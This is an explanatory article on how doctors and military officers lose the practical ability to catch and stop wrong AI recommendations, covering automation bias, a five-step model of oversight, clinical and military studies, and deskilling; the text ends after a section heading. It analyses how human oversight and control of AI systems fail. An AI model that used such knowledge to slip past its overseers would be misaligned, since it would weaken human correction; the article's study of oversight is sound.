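# How people lose the ability to intervene in AI decisions in healthcare and the military

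## What a person needs in order to stop or correct an automated decision

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means keeping a person able to check what an AI system recommends or does, and to change it where it is wrong. Hospitals use AI systems to find tumours in scans and suggest drug doses. Armed forces use them to find possible targets in surveillance data, and some air-defence systems can fire on an incoming object without waiting for an operator. Hospitals and armed forces usually keep a person formally in charge, such as the doctor who signs a prescription or the officer who approves a strike.

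Official rules rely heavily on the person overseeing an automated system. The European Union's AI Act, which covers medical systems but exempts military ones, expects this person to watch for anomalies, interpret the output and, where necessary, disregard, override or reverse it (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026). The US Department of Defense wants autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" in deciding when to use force (quoted in Wood, *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, 2026).

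To intervene is to stop, change or reverse what an AI system recommends or does. Overriding is a narrower kind of intervention, in which a person replaces the system's decision with their own when the decision is made. For example, a doctor overrides the system by rejecting a dose it suggests. If the doctor approves the dose, then reconsiders and phones the ward to stop it from being given, that is an intervention but not an override.

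A person can have the formal right to stop or correct an automated decision, through a job description, a signature box or a button on a screen, without the practical ability to do so. That ability depends on what the particular person on duty could do if a recommendation were wrong during their shift. Mitchell and colleagues observe that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do, yet contain little on whether anyone can realistically do it at each decision point. For that reason, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends evaluating oversight by detection, quality of intervention, time, mental load and recovery, and not merely by the presence of an approval button. Fink, whose legal analysis of Article 14 of the EU AI Act appears in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), warns that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", held responsible for failures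 that nobody in that position could realistically have prevented.

### When software recommends and when it acts

A decision support system is software that recommends or ranks options and leaves the final act to a person, while an autonomous system acts without a person approving each act. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, distinguishes the two by how they lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something prevents it. When a decision support system makes the same mistake, a person must accept the output and act on it before anyone is harmed, which in theory provides a safeguard.

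Institutions have people oversee these systems in two main ways. Under prior approval, which engineers call "human in the loop", the system does nothing until a person agrees. Under supervised autonomy, or "human on the loop", the system acts unless a person stops it. A person's absence or distraction therefore delays treatment when a doctor must approve each dose, but allows a missile to launch when an operator has to veto the launch to stop it. Under supervised autonomy, the person can intervene only during the veto window, the time between learning what the system will do and the last moment at which anyone can stop it. Military writers also describe some systems as "off the loop", which Wood defines as systems that nobody can guide or override after deployment.

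The same machine can switch between different levels of human control. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a selected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), prior approval degrades into rubber-stamping when cases arrive quickly, while supervised autonomy depends on human vigilance, which declines over time.

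Decision support can become automatic in effect even when a person signs each decision. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes the final action, Z, as depending on what the human selects, X, and what the automation selects, Y. In decision support the human makes the last choice, so Z = X. If the human always selects what the system recommends, then X = Y, and therefore Z = Y, which is the result of letting the system act alone. The signature may still have legal consequences, but it no longer affects the outcome. Frequent agreement does not prove that this has happened, since a doctor with an excellent system should agree with it nearly always. The evidence lies in what the human chooses when the system is wrong. Formal review that rarely changes a wrong decision is called nominal oversight.

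Blanchard and Bruun argue that speed and automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output despite evidence that it is wrong, can at worst lead military operators to passively approve what appears on the screen. The armed force is then using decision support as a "de facto" autonomous weapon. Some experimental programmes also connect the recommending software to fire control, so that it cues the weapon automatically for the user. Blanchard and Bruun's main example from a current war is Habsora, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza to recommend targets. A human formally authorises each strike, but the reported process is fast and leaves little to interrupt the move from recommendation to attack. They argue that the human role there could become empty if nobody carefully sets who may authorise what and under which conditions, but they do not say that it already has.

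Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long sorted the division of work between people and machines into levels of automation. Sheridan and Verplank first proposed a scale of ten levels. At one level, in the version reproduced in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), the computer gives the human a limited time to veto an action before it acts. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work by function: a designer can automate the acquisition of information, its analysis, the selection of an action or its implementation. A hospital can therefore have a machine do all the analysis and still leave the final act entirely to a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also stressed that automation changes what people do and does not merely reduce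 their work. Dekker and Woods objected that lists of levels make dividing the work look far too easy, as though technology could simply replace a person.

### Two wrong recommendations

Two invented cases illustrate how much a person needs in order to stop or correct an automated decision. In the first, a junior doctor on a night shift is admitting a woman with a blood clot in her leg. The hospital's decision support system recommends a dose of a blood thinner based on her weight. Because of a typing error, her record lists her weight as 92 kilograms instead of 52, so the recommended dose is about 77 percent too high, enough to risk serious bleeding. In the second, an officer in an operations room receives a recommendation to strike a house as an enemy command post. The system based the recommendation on phone signals and vehicle movements from two weeks earlier. The fighters have since left,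 and three families have moved in.

The doctor and the officer each first have to notice that something is wrong. The doctor's screen shows the dose and a green tick, but the patient's weight is two clicks away. The officer's screen shows a map and a high match score, but no date for the phone data. Nothing on either screen looks odd, and if they look no further, they won't use their skill or authority to intervene.

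A person who notices a possible error also needs enough knowledge to judge it correctly, because someone who explains the doubt away will still approve the decision. If the doctor thinks the dose is high for so slight a patient, she has to know the usual dose per kilogram well enough to trust her own arithmetic over the software's, and to rule out that the software has allowed for something she missed. An officer who sees children's clothes on a washing line in the drone video has to know that fighters sometimes use inhabited houses, and what further evidence would show whether they are using this one.

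The judgement also has to come in time. The nurse gives the evening injections at ten, and four other patients are waiting for the doctor. Weighing the woman takes five minutes if the ward has a working scale. Finding recent pictures of the house takes twenty minutes, but the officer's aircraft can stay over the area for only six more.

Both then need the authority to refuse. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) points out that the AI Act requires overseers to have this authority, along with the necessary skills and training, although what that entails is disputed. Even someone who has the authority under the rules may find it hard to use. Local policy lets the doctor depart from the recommended dose only with a senior colleague's agreement, and that colleague is at home and not answering the phone. No rule stops the officer from saying no, but his commander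 has asked twice this week why his section approves so few targets.

Finally, the person needs a working way to stop or change the action. A doctor may cancel an order on her screen while the nurse is still working from a list printed earlier. An officer may try to call off a strike over a radio link that drops out for forty seconds. If the weapon leaves the aircraft before the link returns and nobody can divert it, his decision has no effect, even though it was correct and he had the authority to make it. In the terms of *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, an agent that consults a person only after taking an irreversible action has notified that person without giving them control.

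### The control loop behind the steps

These five requirements fit a more general theory of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, the doctor needs to be able to get her patient safely treated, with the software or in spite of it, but she does not need to control the software itself.

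In this account, a person or an organisation pursues a goal through a control loop with three functions. Sensing gathers the relevant facts, decision-making uses them to choose an action, and intervention carries it out. The loop then repeats, and sensing now includes the effects of the last intervention. A failure in any one function can break the loop. When a dose is wrong, noticing it is part of sensing and judging it is part of decision-making. If the order to cancel it never reaches the nurse, the intervention has failed. In a medical example from Chin and colleagues, a doctor correctly decides to give antibiotics, but the intervention fails only because the drug takes too long to arrive, and the infection spreads.

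Time and authority matter because of a further condition, requisite variety, which the paper takes from the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby. A controller needs enough capacity to deal with the disturbances that the surroundings produce. Capacity includes speed, so a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year cannot keep a room warm, however strong the heater. The paper also distinguishes what a system can do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will in fact do (its effective variety). A lack of authority can make the second smaller than the first. The doctor is physically able to press "cancel", but because of hospital policy she will not do so at night without a senior colleague.

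Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control is meant and at what level. If a pharmacist catches a wrong dose that the doctor failed to stop, the doctor has lost control of the prescription, but the hospital has kept control of the patient's treatment. A military headquarters that wants a high rate of strikes may be reaching that goal even when an officer can no longer refuse one. Losing control also does not automatically cause harm. As long as the system's recommendations are right, a doctor who could not have stopped a wrong one signs the same approvals as a doctor who could, so an institution can go a long time without learning which kind of doctor it employs.

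### The chain as a product

Each step helps only if the steps before it have succeeded. The probability that a person stops a given error is therefore a product of five probabilities:

P(stopped) = P(N) × P(J | N) × P(T | N, J) × P(A | N, J, T) × P(M | N, J, T, A)

N stands for noticing the error, J for judging it correctly, T for doing so in time, A for having the authority to refuse, and M for having a working way to intervene. The vertical bar means "given that", so P(J | N) is the probability that a person judges the error correctly, given that they have noticed it.

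Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each of the five steps succeeds nine times in ten. The probability that the overseer stops or corrects an error is then 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so roughly four errors in ten still get through. If any one step falls to 0.3 while the others stay at 0.9, the probability drops to about 0.20. Perfecting the other four steps would raise it only to 0.30, because a product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor. Doubling the weak step to 0.6 would raise it to 0.39. A better display and a refresher course therefore do little for an officer who has six minutes to make a check that takes twenty.

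The formula describes one person with one chance to catch one error. Many medical decisions are repeated. The blood thinner is due again in the morning, and a different doctor may look at the chart before then, but there is no second chance to stop a strike. The formula also covers only cases in which the system is wrong, so an overseer who refused every recommendation, including the correct ones, would score well on it and do a great deal of damage.

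Wood would object to this focus on the moment of decision. He argues that a weapon can remain under its user's control even when nobody can call it back, if people set limits before launch on where, when and against what it may operate. It is disputed whether such limits are enough for meaningful human control, in which people can understand, influence and answer for what a system does.

Most institutions would respond to a success rate of 0.59 by adding a second reviewer. If a pharmacist checks every prescription with the same success rate, and independently of the doctor, the chance that one of them stops the error rises to 0.83. Independence is hard to achieve, however, because the pharmacist may see the same wrong weight on the same screen and may assume that the doctor has checked it. If the pharmacist catches only a fifth of the errors that the doctor has missed, the combined chance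 is 0.67. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, cites research on "social loafing", in which people feel less responsible for a task when they share it. She suggests that people may also shift responsibility to the computer, as if it were another member of the group, and she recommends involving as few people as possible in a decision. That advice conflicts with the practice of adding reviewers, but she offers it as a conjecture and calls for more research.

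The steps of a single person's chain can also fail together. The formula allows for this because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, but measuring the five steps separately and multiplying their averages ignores it. For example, a ward might have calm nights half the time, when every step succeeds, and hectic nights the other half, when each step succeeds eight times in ten. Every step averages 0.9, so multiplying gives 0.59. The true average is about 0.66, but the doctor stops every error on calm nights and only about a third on hectic ones. Chin and colleagues make a related point about a worker overseeing an assembly process too complex for that worker's abilities. The worker freezes and drops out of the process, and the oversight fails "in a predictable way".

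Military accidents also show how noticing an error, judging it and having time to act depend on one another. During the Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Cummings reports that the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, that their displays were confusing and often incorrect, and that they lacked training for so complex a system. A confusing display also leaves less of those ten seconds for making the decision. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard. The ship's controllers believed the aircraft was descending towards them when it was climbing away. Their display didn't show how fast its altitude was changing, so they had to compare readings from different moments and work out the difference in their heads, on scratch pads or on a calculator, during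 a battle.

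## Noticing that the system is wrong

The doctor in the first invented case can see that her patient is slight. If she still approves a dose meant for a patient of 92 kilograms, she makes an error of commission, which means following wrong advice despite having evidence against it. Suppose the software also warns of dangerous drug combinations but shows no warning for this patient. If the doctor therefore doesn't check the list of the patient's other medicines, and one of them also thins the blood, she makes an error of omission. In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, Van Zyl (2026) describes this second error as failing to act because the AI did not prompt the clinician to do so.

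Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, covers both errors. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) repeat a 1996 definition in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, in which automated systems become a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". People use the system as a shortcut instead of looking for themselves.

A missing warning is harder to notice than wrong advice because it puts nothing on the screen to disagree with. The person has to search for a problem that nobody has pointed out, so a habit of questioning recommendations does little to help. Most experiments test only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. They also seldom show whether a doctor who accepted a wrong diagnosis failed to notice the error or noticed it and misjudged it.

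### Why people check less

Checking has a certain cost and an uncertain benefit. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the probability that a check reveals an error, L the loss that catching it prevents, and c the cost of the check. On average, a check is worth making when

e × d × L > c

Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches four out of five errors, and each error caught saves ten hours of later treatment. If one in twenty recommendations is wrong, a check saves 24 minutes of treatment on average. If one in two hundred is wrong, it saves 2.4 minutes, which is less than the five minutes it takes. The result is very different when an error can kill a patient, so a hospital may want checks that a tired doctor, considering only her own time, will skip.

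A systematic review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), concluded that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People also defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026).

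Horowitz and Kahn define automation bias as relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. By that definition, someone who skips a check on an excellent system and misses one error may have acted sensibly. An experiment that counts only how often people follow wrong advice measures how often they fail as a safeguard, but not whether they trusted the system too much.

### Medical experiments with wrong advice

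In an early benchmark study, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from no finding to strong suspicion of cancer. With each image, the radiologists saw a grade that they believed came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first ten grades were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

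In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of the clinical evidence, Sánchez (2026) reports that inexperienced readers graded 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 81.3 to 24.8 percent. Very experienced readers did better when the suggestion was wrong, but their share still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

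*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* makes clear that the starting level of about 80 percent is the radiologists' accuracy with correct advice, not their accuracy when working alone. If correct suggestions improved their accuracy, wrong ones reduced it by less than 60 points compared with unaided reading. The suggestions were also wrong in 30 percent of the test cases, far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. Sánchez accepts the experiment as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not as an estimate of the effect in routine screening.

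*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that does include unaided reading. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. In some scans the AI marked an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated these scans normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Among moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Experience therefore protected readers fully here but only partly in the mammography experiment, although 30 readings per group are too few to be sure.

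Language models give a different kind of advice, written in fluent prose. The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received the model's unaltered suggestions. For the other group, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. About 70 percent of the participants consulted the model, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, and the physicians who received flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

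The course did not prevent the effect. It may have reduced it, but Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell to a similar extent under both labels. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice when people are unsure, and a human second opinion could mislead a doctor in much the same way.

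### Catching an extreme dose

Physicians did far better in a simulated intensive-care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care physicians treated a mannequin for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients, the physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI recommendation, and chose again. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. One would have sharply increased the dose of the pressure-raising drug for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

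The researchers then asked whether the physicians would stop a recommended treatment if a machine were about to administer it automatically. The physicians said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe treatments (about 63 of 76) and 29 percent of the safe ones. The study's headline figure of 92 percent for unsafe treatments also counts cases in which a physician asked for a senior opinion, because the researchers assumed the senior colleague would have refused.

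Several features of the study made the errors easier to catch. The physicians had no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the tool on new patients. The unsafe doses were also extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge could have inflated the stopping rate. The 19 physicians whose eye movements were tracked fixated on unsafe recommendations 37 percent more often than on safe ones, but they did not check the chart or the monitor more often. Apparently the number itself looked odd to them. That would not help the doctor with the blood thinner, because the recommended dose is normal for a heavier patient, and she could catch the error only by checking the chart or weighing the patient.

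Physicians can also be influenced by a recommendation they refuse. Festor and colleagues measured how far physicians moved their doses towards the AI's after seeing its recommendation, and found no significant difference in the size of the shift between safe and unsafe recommendations.

### Distrusting advice and accepting it

People sometimes accept a recommendation despite doubting it. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) is a pilot study in which 59 nurses and 9 physicians were given 21 short written cases, each with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 568 of the 680 correct recommendations (84%) and 374 of the 748 wrong ones (50%), although they rated their trust in the wrong ones about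 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale.

After every case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost points accordingly. By the last case, each had seen the system fail at least ten times. Even so, their average trust fell by only about half a point over the series, and a separate analysis found the decline in just one of the two sets of cases.

The result is weak evidence of how often nurses would accept bad advice on a ward, because the participants came from a paid online panel and nobody checked their licences. Diagnosis is also not a nurse's usual task, and the study did not test whether participants could diagnose the cases unaided, so some may have accepted wrong answers because they had no better one. The result does show that a survey of trust is a poor substitute for counting what people accept, since a hospital's staff could report suitable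 scepticism of a system and still approve many of its mistakes.

### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) found in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* that dermatologists relied little on an AI's ratings. They showed 223 dermatologists 24 images of skin lesions and asked them to rate each on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. The dermatologists then saw the AI's rating and could change their own. They knew the AI was about 80 percent accurate, and it misclassified 5 of the 24 images.

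The dermatologists mostly stuck to their first answers, which protected them from bad advice but also made them miss most of the good advice. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept the right answer in 487 of 569 cases (86 percent). When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10 percent). They therefore gave up a right answer for wrong advice in 14 percent of cases, somewhat more often than they gave up a wrong answer for right advice. Someone who could spot the AI's errors should show the reverse pattern. Measured by how far they moved the slider, the dermatologists did follow correct advice more than incorrect advice, but the difference was very small.

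Whether people judge a case before seeing the AI's answer may explain part of the contrast with the mammography experiment. Küper and colleagues had the dermatologists give their own answer first, as Festor and colleagues did with their intensive-care physicians. In the nurse-dominant pilot, the recommendation appeared on the same screen as the case, and participants failed to catch half of the wrong ones. People who have already written down an answer can notice a disagreement by comparing the two, whereas people who see the AI's answer first have to think of an alternative while looking at a plausible answer. The studies also differ in task, in how glaring the errors were and in what participants knew about the system, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of order.

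Evidence from real consultations is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, which is evidence against the fear that physicians simply copy what a language model writes. The result is weaker evidence about whether physicians notice errors, because the analysis did not examine how they responded to wrong output.

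### When the system stays silent

The clearest clinical evidence on errors of omission comes from an eye-tracking study, reviewed by Sánchez, of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. The readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, they found a median of 71 percent when they worked alone and 39 percent when they had the AI. They evidently felt reassured when the AI left a cancer unmarked.

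The study is small, and its test set deliberately included many AI errors, so Sánchez treats it as suggestive evidence that needs confirmation. It still matters for how hospitals monitor oversight, because a log of the recommendations that doctors reject won't show a cancer that both the AI and the doctor missed. The hospital finds out months or years later, if the patient returns with symptoms.

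### Evidence from the military

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, surveying 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, judging by features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw a suggestion from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct, and whether its source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

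Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a middling background in AI, measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience, were the most likely to switch their answer after AI advice. In their statistical model, people with the least background switched in 20 percent of cases, those in the middle in 25 percent, and those with the most in 16 percent. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. People also switched more often in difficult rounds, when the source of the advice had supposedly been tested extensively, and when they had done badly in the practice rounds.

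These figures measure how often participants relied on advice, whether or not switching was a mistake, because they include participants who moved from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing between two options, so many had good reason to take advice.

In 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and distinguished right AI advice from wrong. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated participants aged 25 or under from the original experiment. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer from the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right; for trials with wrong AI advice,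 the researchers' model gives rates of about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians.

The cadets were also better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice against 52 percent. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain it, but say they cannot prove this. The cadets did respond to evidence about the source, switching in 8.5 percent of cases when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was not. The young civilians barely distinguished between the two.

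Very little is known about automation bias in serving officers. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence of it in a military population, but their participants were students who took a survey lasting about 12 minutes for a small amount of course credit. They list non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers among the groups that researchers still need to test. Their design also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The officer in the second invented case faces something closer to an omission, because nothing on his screen shows that the phone data are old.

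Accidents suggest that an organisation's habits can matter as much as an individual's, because a unit can teach its operators to rely on the automated system. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 partly to faults in the system that distinguished friendly aircraft from hostile missiles, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

### Rare errors and less reliable reviewers

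A good system makes few errors, and people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner and to need stronger evidence before reporting a find.

Test sets can hide the low-prevalence effect because they often contain far more cancers than real screening does. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), which studied how prevalence and AI support influence breast radiologists, used one cancer for every healthy case. In a large Swedish screening trial, standard reading found five cancers per 1,000 women. Applying the effect to AI errors is an extrapolation, since they are a different target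 from tumours, though Lyell and Coiera's finding about consistently accurate automation is consistent with it. If this holds, a radiologist who meets one wrong suggestion in 500 may be less likely to catch it than one who meets 12 in 40, as in the mammography experiment, which critics reasonably say had a much higher error rate than real systems.

A more accurate system can therefore make the reviewer less reliable and still reduce the total number of missed errors. If a system is wrong in a share e of cases and the reviewer catches a share r of its errors, then e × (1 − r) of all cases end in an uncorrected error. The table shows three hypothetical systems, each handling 1,000 cases.

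| System | Wrong recommendations | Share the reviewer catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 70% | 30 |
| Somewhat better | 50 | 30% | 35 |
| Much better | 10 | 30% | 7 |

Replacing the original system with the much better one cuts uncorrected errors from 30 to 7 per 1,000 cases, even though the reviewer catches less than half as large a share of the errors. The somewhat better system leaves slightly more errors uncorrected than the original, because it makes half as many errors but the reviewer becomes too much less vigilant. Any system that makes fewer than 30 errors per 1,000 cases leaves fewer uncorrected than the original, even if the reviewer catches none.

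The Swedish trial, MASAI, suggests that AI support can improve breast screening. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI support and 73.8 percent without, with no rise in false alarms and 44 percent less reading work. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten trainee radiologists flagged 82.3 percent of the breasts that two experts considered suspicious after seeing a commercial AI tool's output, up from 72.0 percent before. Some of that improvement may have come from reading the same images a second time.

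These gains are compatible with the eye-tracking study, in which AI made readers worse at finding the cancers it had missed. Taken at face value, that study implies that detection of unmarked cancers falls by 32 percentage points. If the AI fails to mark one cancer in ten, detection across all cancers falls by 3.2 points, which a 3.6-point improvement on the cancers it does mark would offset. But a woman whose cancer the AI misses may still be worse off than if her radiologist had worked alone.

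An institution can also overestimate how much protection its reviewers provide when the total number of uncorrected errors falls. Suppose a hospital finds that its doctors catch 70 percent of the original system's errors and assumes they will catch the same share with a much better system, which makes 10 errors per 1,000 cases. It will expect 3 uncorrected errors per 1,000 cases, but if the doctors now catch only 30 percent, it will get 7. The gap becomes more serious if the system later deteriorates, for instance because the hospital starts to treat a different mix of patients. If the system goes back to making 100 errors per 1,000 cases and the doctors still catch only 30 percent, 70 errors will get through, more than twice as many as before the upgrade.

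Reviewers may not notice such a deterioration, because each sees one case at a time. Sánchez recounts how hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Staff could see the false alerts and grow suspicious, but nothing on the screen showed them the episodes the model had missed.

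## Keeping the skill to judge and to take over

A doctor needs the same knowledge to judge a suspicious dose and to calculate one herself when the software is down. People keep such knowledge by using it, and a system that calculates every dose gives them few chances to. Researchers call the resulting loss of skill deskilling.

### Losing practice at the task

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants, where a control system runs the process and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. An experienced operator can move the process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who once ran the plant by hand and has since only watched it "may now be an inexperienced one". He takes over only in abnormal conditions, which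 demand more skill than ordinary ones. If the readings then look strange, he may be unable to tell whether the plant is faulty or his own clumsy corrections are the cause.

Knowledge fades too. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have. The better a system works, the less often anyone has to take over, so she concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual at night when managers were absent. She used this example to show how much workers value their skill, but the habit must also have kept them in practice.

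Bainbridge doubted that an operator could properly check a computer's decisions, because when the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. This is too pessimistic for many errors that matter in a hospital. The doctor with the blood thinner can catch the wrong weight with only a rough idea of the right dose for a slight woman, but she may lose even that if she never works out a dose herself.

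### Taking over after watching

An operator with the necessary skill can still take over badly if he does not know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over in an emergency does not have time to do this.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how people take over when automation fails. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, and then made it fail. Poorer understanding of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely understood less because they were passively receiving answers instead of working on the problem. The amount of control people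 kept over the task strongly affected how much understanding they lost.

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation, using rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. With more automation, people tended to perform better while the system worked (0.51) and worse when it broke down and they had to do the task by hand (−0.34). Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and four of those found no decline. The correlation was much stronger (−0.90) when the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting an action, as software that recommends a dose or a target does. However, that figure came from only two experiments. Most of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning, in an exchange about this research, doubt that such experiments can predict how people perform in complex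 workplaces, which they regard as essentially unpredictable.

To find out whether people have lost skill, researchers have to measure how well those people work without the system, both before and after they have used it routinely. If someone is slow to take over from the system, that is not in itself evidence of lost skill.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Researchers have done this for colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. A standard measure of endoscopists' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer.

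*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. After the introduction, they worked with the tool on some days and without it on others, as it switched on and off automatically. The researchers compared roughly three months before the introduction with three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while the doctors got used to the tool.

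| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the AI caused the whole fall, then in about 60 of every 1,000 patients examined without it, these doctors missed an adenoma they would have found a few months earlier. The study found no fall in detection of the most dangerous growths. The doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and cancer in six examinations before and eight after. These growths are so rare that a study of this size could easily miss a modest change.

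Doctors using AI also detected adenomas less often than doctors had before it was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison groups could already have been relying on it in their other examinations. But the same figures would appear if patients in the later months had fewer adenomas, since that would lower detection with and without AI.

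### Other explanations for the fall

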